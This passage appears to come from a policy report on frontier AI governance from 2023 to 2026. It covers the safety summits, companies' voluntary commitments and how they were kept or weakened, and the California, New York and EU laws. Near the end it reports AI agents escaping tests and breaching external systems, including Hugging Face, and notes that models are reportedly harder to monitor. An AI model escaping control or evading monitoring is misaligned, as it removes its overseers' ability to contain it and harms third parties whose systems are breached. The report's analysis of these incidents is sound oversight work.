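| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | People, planet and progress |

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later, leaders in Seoul still supported creating safety institutes, but in their declaration they called for cooperation on "AI safety, innovation and inclusivity". In Paris, the host prioritised wider access to AI, its effects on work and its energy use. India made "safe and trusted AI" one of seven themes, alongside others such as science, skills and economic development.

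The choice of hosts is a likelier cause of the summits' wider agenda than the changes of government in the United States and Britain. France has AI companies to promote, and many of the countries India hoped to attract worry more about being left out of AI than about a model escaping control. The agenda began to widen in Seoul, while Biden was president and before Labour took office, so neither Trump nor Kyle can have started it. Nor did the Paris summit follow American wishes, since the United States refused to sign the declaration. The summits kept safety and added other topics, whereas Kyle and Lutnick narrowed the agendas of their institutes.

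### Growth, security or pressure from Washington

Six countries had a body called an AI safety institute by the end of 2024: Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Singapore. All six had growth policies for AI, but only two changed the name, so a growth policy was not enough to cause a renaming. It may still have been necessary, but these six cases cannot show whether it was, because none of the governments was indifferent to growth.

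A change of ruling party seems to explain the name changes better, but South Korea is an exception. Different parties had taken power in Britain and the United States since the institutes opened, while the same parties stayed in power in Japan, Canada and Singapore. South Korea's opposition won the presidency in June 2025, but the institute there kept its name.

Security concerns explain the changes in institutes' mandates better than the changes in their names. Britain, the United States and Japan all gave more weight to cyberattacks and weapons as models improved, and Canada's partnership with Britain moved the same way, but Japan and Canada did not rename their institutes. These cases are also not fully independent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain often helped other countries to set up their institutes, and the Japanese governing party wanted to use the British one as a benchmark.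 Japan may have turned to security in response to the same threats, or partly because it was copying Britain.

Pressure from Washington is the hardest of the three to judge, because it would mostly happen in private. Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection, and according to Japan's Cabinet Office, both have memoranda with the United States that promote industry standards, among other things. Both kept "safety", so any American campaign against the word was either weak or unsuccessful. American pressure is more likely to have influenced the network. The United States had launched it and hosted the San Diego meeting, and "measurement" is a word a standards agency would naturally use. But Britain had already dropped "safety" too, so the network's two strongest members no longer used the word, which gave it an obvious reason to change even without American pressure.

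Britain may be more exposed to American pressure than the others because its institute depends heavily on early access to American models. In 2026, after reports that the White House had restricted this access, Britain's AI minister had to confirm that the country would keep it, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. This dependence gives Washington leverage over the British institute that it hardly had over Japan's, which until recently tested almost nothing. The reports came more than a year after Kyle's speech and are not evidence that anyone used this leverage in February 2025.

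## Whether companies kept their promises, 2023–2026

In 2023 and 2024, companies made many promises to governments, including the early access on which Britain's institute depends. Judging by the public evidence, they mostly kept the promises that required little of them, such as describing what a new model can do. They did worse on promises that were expensive or awkward to keep, and outsiders cannot check some of those at all.

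### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) divides the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. The team looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

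On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, met 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. The researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Some of the later signatories develop few models, so a promise to protect model weights barely applied to them.

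| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models passed automatically |
| Public reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
| Research on social risks | 55% | Wording such as "protecting children" is hard to judge |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 got one point for joining a consortium run by US AISI |
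| Testing for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The study is inconsistent about companies' average score on model weights. Its abstract reports 17%, but a detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. The lower figure is probably right, because the text also states that eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks, and both are true only if Palantir scored zero.

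A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. A company that guards its weights well but discloses nothing about it therefore scores the same as one that leaves them unprotected. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to get two of the three points, so the others could presumably have disclosed something.

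Scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A published description of a practice also does not prove that staff follow it. The 53% is best read as a measure of how much companies disclosed, and their actual compliance could be higher or lower.

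Finding out whether a company kept its promises would take a reviewer with access to the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how such a review could work. The reviewer lists all the company's commitments, then either grades each one as written or first turns it into specific controls, as auditors do in finance. Grading commitments as written is quicker, but vague ones leave a lot to the reviewer's interpretation.

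### The missed Seoul deadline

Signatories of the Seoul commitments of May 2024 promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, a promise that anyone could check. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted only four companies that had one in September 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 signatories still had not published one. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai.

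Some companies that signed the Seoul commitments still had not published a safety framework in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework at Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, and recommended that Mistral, the French signatory, publish a full one. According to the institute, Z.ai defers entirely to government guidance, which is a coherent policy but not what the company agreed to in Seoul.

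A draft was enough to meet the deadline. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists xAI's first document as a draft dated 10 February 2025, the day before Vance spoke in Paris. xAI replaced it with a barely altered version ten days later and made its first substantial revision in August.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve published frameworks between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. A company could score badly and still keep every promise it made in Seoul, because the 65 criteria come largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

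One result does bear directly on the Seoul text, which asks companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most also kept phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

### The newest index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where 4.0 is an A, and warns that the grades do not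 certify any model as safe to use.

The index partly avoids the problem of silence, because the institute also surveys companies on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies took part for the first time in the previous edition. But nobody can reproduce the grades, because the experts choose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Several of the seven experts are also prominent critics of the industry.

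The index also measures more than promises. On safety frameworks, the institute gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D-, although neither had published a framework, and gave Mistral an F. The reviewers said the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so a low grade for either is not evidence that it broke a promise.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, and that some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

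### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free to everyone on 25 March 2025 and called it the company's most capable model, but published nothing about safety tests. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of frontier AI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the company considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the lack of a safety report appeared to violate promises Google had made at the White House and in Seoul.

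A six-page document followed later in April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version. A longer report appeared in late June.

On 29 August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by PauseAI (2025). Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated safety commitments as optional. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI".

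Google's first defence, that the model was experimental, was weak because a model that anyone can use carries the same risks whatever its maker calls it. Its later defence was better, because the White House text sets no deadline for a report and Google did eventually publish one. The lawmakers had a stronger case on the promise companies made in Seoul to disclose how outsiders such as governments take part in their testing. In April, Google would not tell journalists whether any government agency had tested the model. But this promise has no deadline either, and Google answered the question in August.

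Meta's document for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, Fortune noted, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. That argument is defensible under the White House wording, which covers only models more powerful than the frontier. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment clearly and to set a timetable for future reports, which would have closed two of the gaps that made the dispute possible.

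### When the British institute got the model

Google said that the British institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not say when. The company told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after releasing it on 25 March. It had not answered an earlier press question about the timing, so the public found out five months late.

Testing after release can still find flaws for the company to fix, but it comes too late to influence the decision to release or to warn the government beforehand. It is less certain whether Google broke a promise, because neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul text clearly obliged companies to give a government early access. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the companies that had reportedly not given early access by April 2024 broke one.

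Public scores are also unreliable on this subject. Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing information with a government, because those two had signed agreements with US AISI. Google got no credit, though it says the British institute checks its models. An institute could settle such questions by publishing a list of the models it received and when, but it would risk annoying the companies whose goodwill it relies on.

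### Promises that companies can rewrite

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The Seoul text permits this if the company explains the change publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example of this in practice.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A year later, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and admitted several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal. It deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but it responded to the missed deadline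 by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for the first time. That month it also narrowed the level's security standard. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, but now it excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic described this as a minor revision.

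The largest change came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0. Anthropic now keeps two lists: what it will do whatever its competitors do, and what the whole industry ought to do. The stricter safeguards are mostly on the second list, and in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the company states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong claim that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
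- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company probably could not achieve the highest safeguards alone. RAND, an American research organisation, had called the top level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

These rest on the argument that if one careful company pauses while its competitors carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. An executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

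The argument has some force, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. If several companies each make their restraint depend on the others', each can wait for the rest to act. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, pausing while others did not, had not yet arisen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document.

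The new version also added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, have outside experts review it. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, the power to approve the reviewers. Outsiders should learn more from these reports than they did from the old policy, although reporting a risk is a weaker protection than promising not to take it.

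OpenAI made the main revision to its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. Fortune reported that the company would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that stronger models needed more planning, that more frequent releases needed tests the company could run at scale, and that it had learned from experience. OpenAI presented the result as a sharper focus with stronger requirements.

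Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. But OpenAI writes the safeguards itself, and its leaders may reject its internal safety group's advice on whether they are good enough.

Zhu measured how common such changes are by tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. For each change that altered what a company had to do, he checked whether the company disclosed it in its announcement or list of changes. The table shows the latest traced revisions at six of the companies, including Google DeepMind's last two.

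| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Absent from the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 27 |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 34 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
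| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Across the twelve revisions, companies weakened, removed or moved 75% of the existing commitments that they changed in substance. This figure excludes new commitments. When those are included, weakenings make up just under half of all changes, which is a fairer measure for companies such as Meta that mostly added text.

Zhu's findings about explanations are more troubling, since companies were allowed to change their commitments only if they explained the changes. Where companies published an account of their revisions, they left out 30% of the changes and described another 34% only in general terms. Companies did not fully identify 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that tightened one. xAI published no account of any of its revisions.

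Readers could miss some changes to companies' commitments, as two examples show. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI research accelerating substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. It deleted the number and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access". It replaced this with a clause that lets it use outside evaluation at its discretion, and did not mention the change in its twelve-item list of changes.

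The exact percentages call for some caution because Zhu wrote the rules for classifying changes and made the final decisions, and the only other coders were versions of Claude, Anthropic's own model. The share of changes not fully identified also falls from 64% to 49% when counted by section of a document instead of by single commitment. Zhu does not claim that companies hid changes on purpose. The people who write accounts of the changes may just be more eager to describe what is new.

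### What the chemical industry learned

Other industries have tried promises without penalties for much longer. The most studied case is Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989 to reduce accidents and pollution. It followed a deadly chemical disaster in 1984, and according to Nash, public distrust of the industry drove the association to act. Trade associations have generally adopted such codes only where people think an industry is unsafe or unable to control itself, which describes frontier AI in 2023 fairly well.

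Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses three ways such a programme can fail. Poor performers may join to benefit from the other members' reputation (adverse selection). Members may reduce their efforts after joining (moral hazard). Companies that stay out may benefit from the industry's better reputation without doing the work (free riding). An earlier Australian study by Cunningham (1994), *Policing Pollution*, also identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care.

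In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested two predictions about the programme. Supporters expected membership to spread good practice through example and peer pressure, while critics expected companies to exploit the lack of penalties. The results favoured the critics, and King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

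The sanctions need not come from a law. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and have clear and impartial checks, often by third parties. Responsible Care itself improved after the criticism. A representative told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that the industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

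The AI commitments mostly lacked both of King's conditions. Seven of the twelve companies with safety frameworks scored zero on internal audit, let alone independent audit, and the threat of American regulation faded after January 2025. Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 fits this account closely, because the company cited the political climate as one reason for promising less. PauseAI's campaign over Gemini got some answers from Google, but only after the model had been in public use for five months.

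The comparison has limits. Researchers can measure a factory's pollution before and after it joins a programme, but nobody has a similar measure of how much catastrophic risk an AI company creates. Responsible Care also varies widely between countries. *Voluntary Codes* notes that in many of them a company can belong to the industry association without joining the programme, so the American results may not hold everywhere.

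Incentives differ too. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the chemical industry as a whole had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production, so companies often saved money by polluting less. An AI company similarly benefits from protecting its model weights, which are among its most valuable property, but it has no such incentive to hold back a finished model while its competitors release theirs.

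## Laws that turn safety promises into duties, 2025–2026

King and Lenox found that self-regulation in the chemical industry was hard to sustain without sanctions. Since September 2025, California and New York have added sanctions to AI companies' promises by requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and penalising those that don't follow them. Legislators don't have to decide which tests are good enough or how much risk is too much, because each company sets those standards in its own framework. The European Union instead put the main duties in the law itself.

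### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the figure Biden used in his 2023 order. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties, chiefly a short report on each model, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It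 does not cover bias or loss of privacy.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the words of the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025). Without "comply with", this would be a disclosure rule. The framework has to describe how the company approaches a list of topics, including:

- national and international standards
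- thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- safeguards, and how the company reviews them before release
- assessments by outsiders
- the security of unreleased model weights
- risks from the company's own internal use of its models

Developers must also publish a report on each new model no later than its release. For large developers, the report must include the model's capabilities, the results of risk assessments and any third-party evaluations, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. This deadline rules out the kind of delay seen in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's first safety document. A company could still argue, as Google did, that a release was experimental, because the law does not count access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment. That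 argument would be hard to make for a free product open to everyone.

Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, companies may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must then describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The Seoul commitments had a similar exception for secrets but did not require companies to keep a record that an investigator could later ask for.

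Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists these reports among the law's main obligations. The public can report incidents too. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) notes that the incident reports and summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will mostly not see them.

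Late in the bill's passage, lawmakers narrowed the definition of an incident by limiting some categories to events that result in harm, according to the California Legislature. A model that escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone might therefore not count, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

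SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This probably protects a company that honestly overrates its safeguards, but not one that reports tests it never ran.

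A large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for this penalty. The law does not let people harmed by a model claim compensation or let rivals enforce a developer's promises. Employees whose work concerns these risks can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a danger or a breach, and can recover lawyers' fees if they win.

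Before passing the law, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also dropped a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they followed their own rules. Without audits, the Attorney General depends on employees, incidents and the company's own documents to learn of a breach. The penalty is also small, at 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest "large" developer, although a long-running breach might count as several violations.

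Little official information is available yet on how the law works in practice. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised figures on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must also produce an annual report, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have broken that rule even while fully following its own framework.

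Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's amended law drops the ban and largely copies California's. It has two tiers of developers and requires large ones to publish frameworks and follow them, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists incident response, ownership disclosures, penalties and oversight as the main differences from California's law. When Hochul signed the original bill, her office announced that companies would have 72 hours to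 report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The most important difference may be the regulator. The law creates a new office with the power to make rules in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). If the office used this power to require more precise frameworks, New York could fix a weakness that California can probably fix only by passing another law.

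### Companies that write their own duties

A company held to its own safety commitments has a reason to write weaker ones. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the Assembly's analysts noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what they disclose.

Suppose again that a model raises novices' success rate on a dangerous laboratory step by ten percentage points. If its developer releases it after promising a limit of five points, the Attorney General has a strong case. If the developer promised only to act on "substantial" help, there is hardly any case. The law therefore creates more legal risk for developers that make specific promises, which gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

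Companies were already loosening their promises before they faced penalties. After missing a testing deadline, for example, Anthropic gave itself more time between tests. Under SB 53, missing the deadline would be a violation, though the fine would presumably be small, and a company could easily avoid another violation by lengthening the interval. Anthropic made a much larger revision in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic did not list legal liability among its reasons.

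The law's defenders have several answers, the simplest being that SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to have a framework. Several Seoul signatories missed their deadline without penalty, but a covered developer without a framework would now face one. However, some of those signatories may be too small to meet the law's thresholds or beyond California's practical reach.

A second answer is publicity. California requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Failing to justify the change is a violation, whereas the omissions Zhu found in companies' own accounts of their revisions had no legal consequence under the Seoul commitments. The justification doesn't have to be a good one, so a developer could comply by saying that its competitors have not stopped.

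Some of the duties don't depend on how a company words its framework. Even if its thresholds are meaningless, a company must report incidents, avoid false statements and not retaliate against whistleblowers. I think these are the stronger parts of both state laws, because a company cannot revise them.

Finally, legislators can tighten the law later, using the published frameworks to see what the best companies do. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that California's technology department can recommend new definitions of terms such as "frontier model", but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. New definitions would change which companies the law covers, but only a new minimum standard would change what those companies must promise.

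### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who provides a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It adds duties for models that may pose "systemic risks", and presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks. This range is closer to the British institute's wide mandate of 2023 than to the narrower one it received in 2025.

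Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it fulfils them.

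The Code therefore differs from SB 53, under which a company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, whatever its contents. In the EU, a company could follow its framework exactly and still break the law if the framework does too little to reduce a systemic risk.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
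| Main standard | The company's own framework | The company's own framework, plus any rules the state office makes | Duties in the AI Act, with the Code as one way to comply |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

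A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate providers, order them to correct problems and fine them. Its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must give access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate it. Neither the British nor the American institute has ever had the power to demand such access.

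Using these powers well is the harder problem. The Commission's AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that several groups and researchers sent EU leaders an open letter in November, warning that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check for itself what companies claim about evaluation results and computing power.

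The Commission also faces political pressure. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A large fine against an American AI company would probably get a similar response.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties.

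The office also sought information about the summer's incidents, in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached external computer systems during tests. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office thought them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

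On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

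### Does the AI Act cover a test that escapes?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before a company places it on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, therefore thinks the Act does not cover the incidents in which agents escaped from tests. He told Euronews that the Act's drafters never foresaw such escapes, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape during development as the company putting it into service (relayed in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

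An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Officials compare such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, affected customers in the EU.

The comparison makes sense as policy but is weaker as law. The exemption depends on whether a company has placed the model on the market, and harm in Europe does not obviously change that. The Commission has at least three better arguments.

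Under the EU AI Act, a model may be "on the market" without being for sale. This matters because OpenAI's technical report, quoted by Andrš (2026) in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, argues from recital 97 of the Act that a developer places a model on the market when it builds it into a system for its own use. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission's own examples include some internal uses. But recital 97 excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI could argue that this exception covers a research model used in a security test. The Commission could answer that it stopped applying when the model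 broke into another company's systems.

Another argument is based on the exemption's exclusion of testing in real-world conditions. An accidental escape is hardly the planned field trial the drafters had in mind, but it does take the test outside the laboratory.

The third does not depend on the escaped model's status. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies already sell models with systemic risks in the EU and must manage those risks properly. If the same weak controls also affected those models, the Commission would have a more ordinary case, but it would need evidence that they did.

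Timing may cause a further dispute, at least for OpenAI. The breach of Hugging Face came to light in July 2026, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required a report in this case but that future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty.

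If the narrow reading prevails, the EU's AI law, the strongest in force, will cover a model only after its developer has decided to use or sell it more widely. The EU would then have little power over unreleased models, and Britain's institute can test those models only if their developers invite it to.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 29 September, the day companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Senator Mark Warner tried to advance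 another bill, but opponents blocked it.

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to California's approach. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. It grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would require frameworks, reports on models and incidents, and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter rules for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also require independent audits, which California's legislators had dropped.

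By December Trahan had a revised version, and two Senate proposals went further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

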